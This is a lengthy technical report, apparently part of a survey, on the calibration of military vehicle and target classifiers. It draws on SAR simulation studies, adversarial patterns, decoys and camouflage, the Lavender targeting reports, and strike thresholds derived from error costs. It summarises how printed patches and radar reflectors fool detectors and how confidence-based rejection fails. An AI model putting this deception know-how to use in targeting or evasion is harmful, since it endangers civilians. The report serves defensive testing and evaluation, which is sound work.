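Real images are scarce for radar too. The Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) in 2019 to study how simulated SAR images differ from measured ones. Each measured image is paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same viewing angle. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), some of the measured images come from MSTAR, so good results on both collections are not fully independent.

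SAMPLE also has ten classes. Five are also in MSTAR, and the other five are American vehicles such as the M1 tank and the M35 truck. The usual split has 806 pairs for training, at depression angles from 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 for testing, at 17 degrees, or about 54 test images per class. If a classifier gave nine in ten of its labels a confidence above 0.95, averaging 0.98, a tester would expect about one mistake per class among those labels. Zero, one or two mistakes would be consistent with both good calibration and some overconfidence.

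SAMPLE is easier than real use in several ways:

- The azimuths cover only 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out the views from directly in front, behind and to the side.
- There is only one version of each vehicle.
- The creators matched their computer models closely to the actual vehicles.
- They shifted the measured images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated image. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* notes that this alignment is difficult without paired data.

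The simulation, however, treats the ground as a uniform rough surface, so the speckle and brightness of the background differ noticeably from those in the measured images.

In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated images alone, and the classifiers identified almost 95 percent of the measured ones correctly. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy dropped to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test. These accuracy figures don't show whether confidence dropped as well.

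### Training on simulated images and testing on MSTAR

In a 2025 study, Camus and colleagues, a French group that includes defence ministry researchers, tried to make the task more realistic. They took one computer model per class from the internet and did not adjust it to match the MSTAR vehicle. They simulated each vehicle every half degree around the full circle, at depression angles of 16, 17 and 18 degrees, which produced 21,600 images. They then tested their classifiers on the measured MSTAR images at 15 degrees.

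They compared two simulators. MOCEM searches the vehicle's computer model for shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as flat plates and corners. Salsa traces rays as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground. In the 2026 study, they varied the simulated ground. The table shows results from both studies and from an earlier one by Delhommé and colleagues, which used MOCEM and physics-based changes to the simulated images.

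| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM, Delhommé and colleagues | 71% |
| MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Salsa | 86.4% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together | 87.9% |
| Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| Salsa, one type of rough ground | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| Salsa, nine types of rough ground mixed | 87% |

None of these results includes confidence scores or an ECE. The classifiers average the outputs of five networks, and in the 2026 study each network also processes 20 slightly shifted copies of the image. Such averaging often improves calibration, but all five networks were trained on data from the same simulator and may share its errors.

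In the 2026 study, single networks trained on the mixed ground correctly classified 93.6 percent of simulated test images and 86.5 percent of measured ones, even though the researchers had altered the simulated images to mislead the networks. Suppose a developer fitted a temperature to those simulated images so that average confidence matched the 93.6 percent accuracy. If average confidence stayed the same on the measured images, it would exceed accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

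The errors were also uneven across classes. The classifier trained on both simulators gave the label "T62" to 20.4 percent of the T72 images and 81.7 percent of the T62 images. MSTAR has 582 T72 images and 273 T62 images at 15 degrees, which gives about 119 wrong "T62" labels and 223 right ones. The label was therefore right at most 65 percent of the time, and less if other vehicles were also mistaken for a T62, although overall accuracy was 88 percent. If the classifier's average confidence in "T62" was near 88 percent, it was badly overconfident about that label. Camus and colleagues note that treating both tanks as one class raises overall accuracy to 92 percent. A single class would be enough for an operator who only needs to know that the vehicle is a tank.

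Simulated test sets can be much larger than measured ones. Salsa produced 648,000 images in less than four hours on one graphics card, about 94 times the number of MSTAR images in the standard split. A test on that many images would leave almost no sampling error in the ECE. But the images all come from ten computer models and one set of simplified physical rules, so the ECE could be very precise and still wrong for measured images. When the ground in the simulated test images differed from the ground in training, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, and a real site may differ in ways the simulator doesn't cover.

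In *X-Fake*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) use a classifier's uncertainty to look for such differences. They train a Bayesian network on measured SAR images to predict a vehicle's class and azimuth. Such a network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. If it is very uncertain about a simulated image, they conclude that the image differs from real ones. This could help a tester discard poor simulations, but like the detectors of unfamiliar data described earlier, it works only if the network is in fact more uncertain about them.

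*Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) proposes Bayesian networks for calibration too, because the performance of ordinary networks drops sharply when a vehicle faces a direction very different from those in the training images. Its example is a ship detector that discards its most uncertain detections. This can raise the accuracy of the remaining detections, but it doesn't show that those with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds*, the study of combined optical and radar images described earlier, measured ECE, but for land cover types, not vehicles.

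Camus and colleagues also repeated their 2025 experiment on another measured dataset, with different targets, viewing angles and radar. The team that trained the classifiers never saw the test images, which avoids one of MSTAR's main weaknesses. Camus and colleagues report similar accuracy but give no figures. They conclude that measured images seem more useful for adjusting simulations and validating classifiers than for training. The tester could also have measured calibration with almost no extra work by recording the classifier's confidence alongside each label.

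## Decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns that are misread with high confidence

Weather and terrain change a classifier's inputs without regard to its mistakes, but an opponent can look for those mistakes and reproduce them. Calibration gives no guarantee against this, because it holds on average over a population of inputs and the opponent chooses some of the inputs.

A calibrated classifier must make some mistakes at any confidence below 1. Suppose a classifier outputs "launcher, 0.95" for 1,000 objects in a test, of which 950 are launchers and 50 are fuel tankers with a long pipe on top. It is perfectly calibrated at that confidence. If the opponent adds 1,000 such tankers to the same mix, the classifier gives that output for 2,000 objects and its accuracy on them drops to 47.5 percent, or to zero if the opponent shows it only such tankers.

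The same argument applies to any classifier that makes confident mistakes. Let t be the engagement threshold, and let E be the set of objects that the classifier mislabels with confidence of at least t. An opponent who can copy one object in E can present the classifier with a stream of copies. On that stream, accuracy is 0 and ECE is at least t. A good calibration result shows only that objects in E were rare in the test set.

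A decoy is an object built to pass for a target. Camouflage hides a real target or makes it look like something else. An adversarial pattern is computed to make a network misclassify an image, although a person may see only a car with a strange print on its roof.

A good decoy fools people as well as networks. If a sensor can't tell decoys from launchers, the correct confidence is the share of launcher-like objects that are launchers. With 20 launchers and 60 decoys, the correct confidence is 0.25, and if the opponent adds 60 more decoys, it falls to 0.14. The base-rate correction described earlier would account for this change, but it requires the number of decoys, which the opponent keeps secret.

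### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about inputs that resemble nothing it was trained on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a large family of networks. A ReLU is an operation that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, use it between layers. The proof has four steps:

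1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, the raw score for each label k is a linear function of the input x, fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.
2. Multiply an input by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the input can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one.
3. In that last region, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The label with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead.
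4. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the confidence in that label approaches 1.

Suppose that in the last region the score for "launcher" is 0.3α + 1 and the score for "truck" is 0.1α + 2. The launcher score is ahead by 3 at α = 20, which gives a confidence of 0.95, and by 9 at α = 50, which gives 0.9999. With a temperature of 2, the confidence still reaches 0.9999, but at α = 95.

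The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have identical coefficients vₖ in any region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear, but this doesn't show transformers are safe.

The theorem also requires input values that can grow without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on image classifiers. They scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four networks, at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images still received confidence above 95 percent.

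In a radial basis function network, scores depend on an input's distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that as this distance grows, the network's confidence falls toward 1/K, where K is the number of labels. They described obtaining the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an important open problem.

Their own remedy was to mix noise images into the training data and penalise the network for any confidence above 1/K on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible about it. The table shows average confidence for a ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

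| Images | Standard training | Plain noise added | Altered noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Plain noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Test images altered to mislead the network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

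The standard network was more confident about deliberately altered images than about genuine ones. On genuine images, its accuracy was 91.1 percent and its average confidence was only about 4 percentage points higher, so an ordinary calibration test would have revealed little of the problem.

The stronger remedy did not reduce accuracy, but it left confidence unchanged on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. Military decoys are likely to resemble the training images too. *Why ReLU networks* also mentions a concurrent method that uses large collections of photographs in place of noise. That method seems closer to what a military system needs, but it requires the developer to guess what unfamiliar objects will look like.

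### Patterns on cars photographed from above

These results come from altered image files. A physical pattern also has to work after printing, in changing light and at different distances. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patterns on and around real cars. They photographed a street from a building at a height of 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the network, which is the worst case for a defender.

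The network was a detector, which draws boxes around objects and scores each box on whether it contains any object. The cars in the examples shown scored above 0.9 without patterns, but two of them scored 0.315 and 0.396 with patterns on their roofs. A pattern on the ground around another car lowered its score from 0.914 to 0.288.

The table compares the digital and physical results for the street. Each figure is the fall in the average score, or the average fall, caused by the pattern.

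| Pattern | Inserted digitally | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern on the roof | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Computed pattern on the ground | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29% | Not tested |
| Random pattern on the ground | 22% | Not tested |

The ground pattern was stronger in digital tests but weaker in physical tests, so a digital test can't replace a physical one. Because the physical test had no random patterns for comparison, some of the fall may have come just from covering part of the roof.

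In sunlight, the roof pattern cut the white car's average score by 71 percent in the street but only 25 percent in the car park. The videos contain 5,783 frames with patterns, but only three cars carried them, so the effective sample is much smaller than 5,783.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital test with the same type of detector. They also measured average precision, which combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Average precision fell from 56 percent to 6 percent with a computed pattern on the roof and to 20 percent with a random one. Their table of physical results repeats Du and colleagues' figures, so the two papers provide only one field test.

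Woo and Lee's two measures sometimes rank patterns differently. One roof pattern lowered the average score by 73 percent and another by 54 percent, but the second caused the larger fall in average precision. A tester who reports only the average fall in score could therefore misjudge which pattern is more dangerous.

These patterns hide cars from the detector rather than causing it to mislabel them. A detector that gives a score of 0.3 to a car that is certainly there is underconfident. If the system displays only boxes that score above 0.5, the car is missing from both the screen and the calibration data, so an expected calibration error (ECE) computed from the displayed boxes would not include this error.

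### Patterns that produce false detections

Patterns can also make a detector report objects that aren't there, which is closer to what a decoy does. For the dataset *APRICOT* (2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patterns in public places. The patterns were designed to make three detectors report everyday objects such as a clock or a suitcase. The table gives the share of patterns for which a detector reported a false object with confidence above 0.30.

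| Detector | Any false object, digital | Any false object, physical | Intended object, digital | Intended object, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

The confidences of these false detections were distributed similarly to those of other detections, so an operator couldn't have used confidence to tell them apart. But 0.30 is far below any sensible engagement threshold, and these rates don't show how many false detections scored above 0.9.

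The physical rates are lower partly because the patterns were smaller. A printed pattern typically filled about 2 percent of the photograph, while a digital one filled 5 to 25 percent. A decoy mainly needs to be detected as the intended object, since a false "kite" would not attract a missile. Even when the pattern was computed for the detector under test, the physical rate for the intended object was only 17 percent for Faster R-CNN, 6 percent for SSD and 3 percent for RetinaNet.

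A classifier can make a confident mistake without a computed adversarial pattern. Basart shows an unaltered photograph that a classifier labels "banana" with high confidence, but labels correctly once the colours change. He also found that the difficult photographs in his collection fooled more than one model. An opponent might therefore find a useful paint colour by trial and error on a classifier other than the one they want to fool, though a photograph mislabelled as a banana is weak evidence about vehicles.

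These experiments show that objects placed in a scene can raise or lower a network's confidence. None of them used a military decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, so they don't give a rate that a military buyer could apply to real decoys.

### Radar images

The evidence for radar comes entirely from simulation. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated small reflectors on and near a vehicle, assuming that the opponent knew the network but not the radar's viewing direction. The reflectors fooled AConvNet, one of the networks Lee and Kim tested for calibration, in 69.1 percent of cases.

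A fooling rate doesn't measure the classifier's confidence in its wrong labels. AConvNet may have been badly overconfident in Lee and Kim's tests, so their results give no reason to expect low confidence.

Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. They point out that SAR images are hard for people to interpret, so users depend on algorithms. A person who would notice a printed pattern in a photograph may therefore miss its radar equivalent.

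*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) sorts the effects of altered radar images into lower confidence, false alarms and missed objects. Only a false alarm can produce an overconfident target label, so a tester who looked only for overconfidence would overlook the other two effects.

### Can the system reject deceptive inputs?

A vendor may reply that the classifier doesn't need to label a decoy correctly if the system detects that the input is unfamiliar and withholds the label. This would prevent many mistaken attacks, and it works well against patterns that look odd. *APRICOT* describes a separate detector, trained only on digital examples, for finding printed patterns. It found about 98 percent of the patterns in the real photographs, with an average precision of 94 percent. It did nearly as well when its training examples were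 random noise, which suggests that bright colours and simple shapes made the patterns easy to detect.

But nobody had designed those patterns to avoid detection. Hein and colleagues tested images that had been altered for that purpose. They set a confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of genuine images, then counted how many altered images it also accepted. With standard training, it accepted at least 99 percent of the altered images on all four datasets. Genuine images mostly had lower confidence than altered ones, so rejecting the least confident inputs would have removed mostly genuine images.

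Training on noise that the researchers had altered to raise confidence reduced the share of misleading images accepted to 28 percent for house numbers and 59 percent for CIFAR-10, but only to 98 percent for CIFAR-100. Training on plain noise was less effective. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network rejected all the plain noise but accepted 98 percent of the altered noise, so a vendor who tested it only on plain noise would have missed the failure.

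These tests cover only rejection by confidence, and other detectors might do better. But in their survey of earlier work, Hein and colleagues knew of only two kinds of defence that later attacks had not broken. One was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on altered images. The other was methods with formal guarantees, which gave reasonable guarantees only for small networks. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which found that accuracy at locating patterns may not reliably show how well a defence works. The tester should therefore check the labels that remain after rejection.

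Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is also unlikely to catch a good decoy, because the decoy resembles the launchers in the training data. Rejection can even help an opponent who uses camouflage, because a launcher that the system declines to label stays hidden unless a person examines the rejected input.

A second sensor would make deception harder because a decoy would have to fool both. But combining the two confidences, as in the earlier radar and camera example, assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. A decoy designed to fool both makes their errors correlated, so the combined confidence is far too high.

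### How to report a deception test

The tester should keep decoys, camouflage and adversarial patterns in a separate deception set and never average them into the overall ECE. In a pooled test, the result would depend largely on how many decoys the tester chose to include. Suppose a classifier gives every label a confidence of 0.95, is right about 95 percent of ordinary objects and mislabels every decoy. Its ECE is 0.019 if 40 of 2,000 objects are decoys and 0.19 if 400 are.

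The main figure should be the share of deceptive objects that the classifier mislabels with confidence above the engagement threshold. This share doesn't depend on how many ordinary objects the test includes. The next table shows a possible report, with invented results and a threshold of 0.90.

| Objects | Number | "Launcher", 0.90 or above | "Launcher", below 0.90 | Rejected | Other label or no detection |
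|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy launchers | 40 | 22 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Trucks with patterns | 40 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| The same trucks without patterns | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 36 |
| Launchers under camouflage | 40 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| The same launchers uncovered | 40 | 34 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The classifier wrongly labeled 55 percent of the decoys "launcher" with high confidence. The rows without deception show how much of each result is due to the pattern or camouflage. Adding trucks with random patterns would be useful, because random patterns also lowered scores in the digital tests. The tester should also split the last column, since "truck, 0.97" for a camouflaged launcher is a confident mistake even though it can't trigger an attack.

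If the 40 decoys were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 55 percent figure would run from about 40 to 69 percent. But even an exact figure would not predict how often the classifier will be deceived in use, because the opponent won't choose decoys at random. Suppose the test used five designs, with eight decoys of each. One design fooled the classifier all eight times, and the other four did so 14 times out of 32. An opponent who discovers this will build only the first design, so the tester should report the rate for the most deceptive design alongside the average.

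The report also needs to separate digital from physical tests and count objects rather than video frames. If the engagement threshold may change, the tester can report results at several thresholds. Du and colleagues did this, and at each threshold they divided the share of frames in which the detector found a car with a pattern by the share in which it found a car without a pattern. The tester should give both shares as well as the ratio, because a ratio of 0.5 could mean a fall from 90 to 45 percent or from 10 to 5 percent.

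Finally, the report should state what whoever made the deceptions knew about the system. In *APRICOT*, patterns computed for one detector usually worked less well on another, so a tester who reuses published patterns may underestimate the danger. The Pentagon's test manual, discussed in a later section, requires counter-AI testing, but testers normally need access to the delivered network to compute patterns for it. If the vendor refuses access, the buyer learns only how the network performs against a weaker opponent, and an update to the network can make that result out of date.

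## A strike threshold applied to civilian and military objects

The deception report in the previous section assumed an engagement threshold of 0.90. To choose a threshold, a military has to decide how sure it must be before it attacks, and therefore how many wrongful strikes it will accept. If the classifier is overconfident, there will be more wrongful strikes than the military decided to accept.

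### The Lavender reports and the Israeli denial

The best-known public case concerns people rather than vehicles. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an article for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of the same name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His unnamed intelligence sources said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. The number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. The Guardian, with which +972 shared its sources' accounts (Fortune, 2024), put the number of people identified at 37,000 (UPI, 2024).

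Passages of the article reprinted by iSideWith and in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) describe how the army came to rely on the system. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender had identified their Hamas affiliation with 90 percent accuracy. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was male.

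The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

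The two accounts conflict on what the software did and how carefully people checked its results. They conflict less on scale. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, finds the evidence more consistent with a pursuit of speed than of accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Lavender's model type isn't public, so it may not be a neural network, and a rating of 90 may never have been meant as a probability of 0.90.

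Even if the reported check took place as described, its result is limited. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone puts the accuracy between about 86 and 93 percent. The staff also reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas. The IDF's own statement of the law refers instead to members of an armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and to people who directly take part in hostilities, and someone affiliated with Hamas could be neither. The accuracy figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample.

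### Accuracy just above the threshold

An average over everyone above a threshold is weak evidence about the people just above it. The table gives an invented example with a rating of 80 as the threshold.

| Rating | People marked | Militants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 90 to 94 | 250 | 230 | 92% |
| 85 to 89 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 80 to 84 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All from 80 up | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

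The overall accuracy is 90 percent, but 40 of the 100 people with the lowest ratings are not militants. Suppose an officer who wants more targets now lowers the threshold to 75, which adds 200 people, of whom 80 are militants. The new average is

(1,000 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.40) / 1,200 = 0.82

The average has fallen by only 8 percentage points, although most of the people added are civilians. An officer deciding whether to move a threshold needs to know the accuracy among the people the move would add or remove.

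Even with calibrated ratings, accuracy at the threshold is lower than average accuracy above it. If 80 percent of the people rated 80 are militants, the share among everyone rated 80 or above is higher because it includes people with higher ratings. But with calibrated ratings, the officer would at least know the accuracy at the threshold. In the example, the ratings from 80 to 84 are badly overconfident, and checking only the average can't reveal this.

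The staff could have run a better check with existing data just by recording each person's rating and reporting the errors by band. A random sample of 300 from these 1,000 people would include about 30 with ratings from 80 to 84, of whom about 12 would not be militants. If the accuracy in that group were 90 percent, the chance of 12 or more errors would be less than 1 in 10,000.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

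The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an object is a military target, C the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a real target. An attack is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Attacking has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p)C < pM, which rearranges to p > C / (C + M)

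If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful strike is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed target.

| Cost of a wrongful strike relative to a missed target | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 |

In the invented ratings example, an army that attacks people with a 60 percent chance of being militants treats a wrongful strike as only 1.5 times as bad as a missed target. It may believe the ratio is 9 to 1 because its average accuracy is 90 percent.

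*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) derives a similar rule for when to order a medical test and includes the cost of a correct action. A correct strike also has costs, such as the munition and harm to bystanders. If these costs total S, the threshold becomes C / (C + M − S). With C at 19, M at 1 and S at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.974. The paper notes that users of a calibrated classifier can change the costs without retraining it.

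Attacking and holding fire are rarely the only options. Suppose a drone can take another look that establishes whether the object is military, at a loss of 0.2 on the same scale. Attacking at once then has a lower expected loss than looking again only if 19(1 − p) is below 0.2, which requires p to be at least 0.989. Holding fire at once has a lower expected loss only if p is below 0.2. At any probability in between, including 0.95, the drone should look again.

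The rule assumes that p is the true probability in the place of use, so it applies after any base-rate correction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) finds that when a predictor's calibration error is known only to be below some limit, the threshold to use can differ from the one for a perfectly calibrated predictor. A cautious military could add the largest plausible overstatement to its threshold. If confidence may be 0.03 too high, a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.98. If confidence may be too high by 0.05 or more, no output is high enough to justify an attack.

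### Two hundred objects above the threshold

Suppose a classifier assigns 200 objects a 0.97 probability of being military, and the strike threshold is 0.95. If the probability is right, 6 of the 200 are civilian. If the true accuracy is 0.90, 20 are civilian.

| Civilian objects among the 200 | Cost of attacking all | Cost of attacking none |
|---|---|---|
| 6, as the classifier implies | 114 | 194 |
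| 10, the break-even point | 190 | 190 |
| 20, the true number | 380 | 180 |

The harms are weighted using the 19 to 1 ratio, with a missed target counting as 1. The classifier's overstatement of 7 percentage points makes attacking look clearly better than holding fire, when the true harm from attacking is more than twice as great.

A low ECE wouldn't rule this out, since it averages the error over the whole test. Two classifiers with the same ECE can have very different consequences. In another invented test, two classifiers each examine 1,000 objects. Each assigns a probability of 0.97 of being military to 200 objects, 0.30 to another 200, and 0.02 to the other 600. The 0.02 is correct, since 2% of those 600 objects are military. The ECE here compares the probability of "military" with the share of military objects in each group.

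| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Military share of objects at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Military share of objects at 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Wrongful strikes at a threshold of 0.95 | 6 | 20 |

Classifier A's error has no effect on any strike, since its user should leave an object alone whether its probability of being military is 0.30 or 0.23. Classifier B's error causes 14 more wrongful strikes than its user expects. A buyer who compared the two by ECE would see no difference.

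### Threshold calibration

Several newer definitions of calibration take the user's decisions into account. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts of a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and decisions that depend on whether the quantity falls below a cutoff. A military equivalent would be a forecast of how long a mobile launcher will stay parked. A commander might send an aircraft only if the forecast gives at least an 80 percent chance that the launcher will stay for half an hour.

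A forecast is calibrated on average if the outcome falls below the forecast's 10 percent point a tenth of the time, below its 20 percent point a fifth of the time, and so on. Threshold calibration requires this separately among the cases in which the user acts and those in which the user doesn't, for every cutoff and required probability. Sahoo and colleagues prove that a user can correctly predict the average loss from any such decision rule, whatever the costs, exactly when the forecast is threshold calibrated.

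The definition doesn't apply directly to a classifier, but a tester can adapt it by comparing mean confidence with accuracy separately above and below the engagement threshold. Classifier B would fail because its mean confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.90. Classifier A would pass above the threshold and fail below it, where the failure matters less.

Checking a single threshold isn't enough, though. Suppose 100 objects have a stated probability of 0.96 and 94 are military, while another 100 have a stated probability of 0.98 and all are military. The stated probabilities imply six errors among the 200, and there are six, so the predicted loss is right. But only 94% of the first 100 are military, which is below the required 95%, so they should not be attacked. The tester would discover this by repeating the check with a threshold of 0.97, which is why the full definition includes every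 threshold.

Sahoo and colleagues stress that a correct average loss guarantees nothing about an individual decision. They prove that their correction method reaches any chosen error level in a limited number of steps, but the proof does not account for the sampling error of a finite test. They rely on experiments to show that the correction works on new data.

### Decision calibration

A single threshold on the probability of "military" treats all civilian objects alike. Suppose a classifier outputs "launcher, 0.96" for two objects and assigns the remaining 0.04 to "truck" for the first and "ambulance" for the second. If the loss is 10 for hitting a truck, 100 for hitting an ambulance and 1 for missing a launcher, the expected loss from attacking is 0.4 for the first object and 4 for the second. The expected loss from holding fire is 0.96 for both. Attacking therefore has the lower expected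 loss for the first object and holding fire has the lower expected loss for the second, even though the label and confidence are the same.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration for such problems. It requires the average loss calculated from the predicted probabilities to equal the real average loss for every user in a chosen group. This guarantees that each user's predicted loss is correct, and that choosing the action with the lowest predicted loss is at least as good for that user, on average, as following the rule of any other user in the group.

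Zhao and colleagues also use this definition to prove that ordinary calibration, which pools all labels and compares confidence with accuracy as ECE does, protects users who either name a label or answer "I don't know", and for whom every wrong label is equally bad. The result does not cover a military user who considers mistakenly striking an ambulance worse than mistakenly striking a truck.

To test decision calibration, the tester sorts the predictions by the action they would lead to, such as attack, look again or hold fire. Within each group, the average predicted probability of every class should match how often that class occurs. The tester then repeats this for other loss functions and looks for the worst mismatch. The number of labelled images needed grows polynomially with the number of actions and classes, whereas for full multi-class calibration it grows exponentially.

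Computation is a further obstacle. In their work on multi-class calibration, Gopalan and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve decision calibration in time polynomial in the number of classes, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as most researchers believe. Zhao and colleagues use an approximation, which they tested on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Their loss function penalized leaving a malignant lesion untreated more than treating a harmless one. Before the correction, the real loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss, and afterwards the two almost matched. With 1,000 classes of photographs, the benefit was smaller and the correction was more prone to overfitting.

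A vehicle classifier with ten or twenty labels is closer to the skin example. A buyer who has already assigned a loss to each kind of error has an easier task than Zhao and colleagues did, because the buyer can use that one set of losses instead of searching over all possible sets.

### Calibration decision loss and its sampling problem

The most demanding measure is calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. It is the most that any user could gain by adjusting the stated probabilities before acting on them, for instance by treating every 0.97 as 0.90. Results are scored so that the best and worst differ by at most 1. The measure lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, which is between 0.0002 and 0.028 for classifiers A and B.

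On this kind of scale, with a wrongful strike at 0.95 and a missed target at 0.05, the user of classifier B loses 0.01 per object by attacking the 200 objects instead of leaving them alone. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that for a yes-or-no decision this loss never exceeds the ECE. The ECE here is 0.014, so the guarantee holds, but it does not rule out any of classifier B's error, because a small average loss can include 20 wrongful strikes.

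*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that nobody can estimate calibration decision loss from a finite sample without further assumptions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that explains why, using a perfectly calibrated predictor whose outputs vary continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. No two outputs in a sample are the same, so with hindsight a user could have picked the right action for each output separately. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the true loss is zero.

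There are two ways around this. Rossellini and colleagues allow only corrections that preserve the order of the probabilities, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. They measure the largest error over any interval of confidence:

cutoff calibration error = max over intervals I of |average of (Y − p) × [p is in I]|

Y is 1 for a military object and 0 for any other, and the bracket is 1 if p lies in the interval and 0 if it doesn't. This quantity can be estimated for any classifier, but the proven margin of error is wide. At 95 percent confidence, it is 22.4 divided by the square root of the number of images. For 300 images the margin is 1.3, which is useless because the quantity can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.02 requires about 1.26 million images. The margin covers the worst case over every interval and every distribution, so the actual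 error is usually much smaller.

A buyer who knows the threshold can do better by fixing one interval in advance, such as 0.95 to 1. A standard bound then gives a margin of 0.02 with about 5,100 images. This margin is still coarse because the formula averages over all images. If a fifth of them fall in the interval, 0.02 corresponds to a gap of 0.10 among those images. Fixing the interval also distinguishes the two classifiers. Both have a cutoff calibration error of 0.014, but the error over this interval is 0 for A and 0.014 for B.

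Bairaktari and colleagues object that corrections which preserve the order of scores do not address some kinds of miscalibration. This matters if an opponent uses deception, since altered images received higher confidence than genuine ones in Hein and colleagues' tests. If decoys tend to score 0.999 and real launchers 0.97, a sensible user would trust a score of 0.97 more than one of 0.999, but a correction that preserves order cannot make that reversal.

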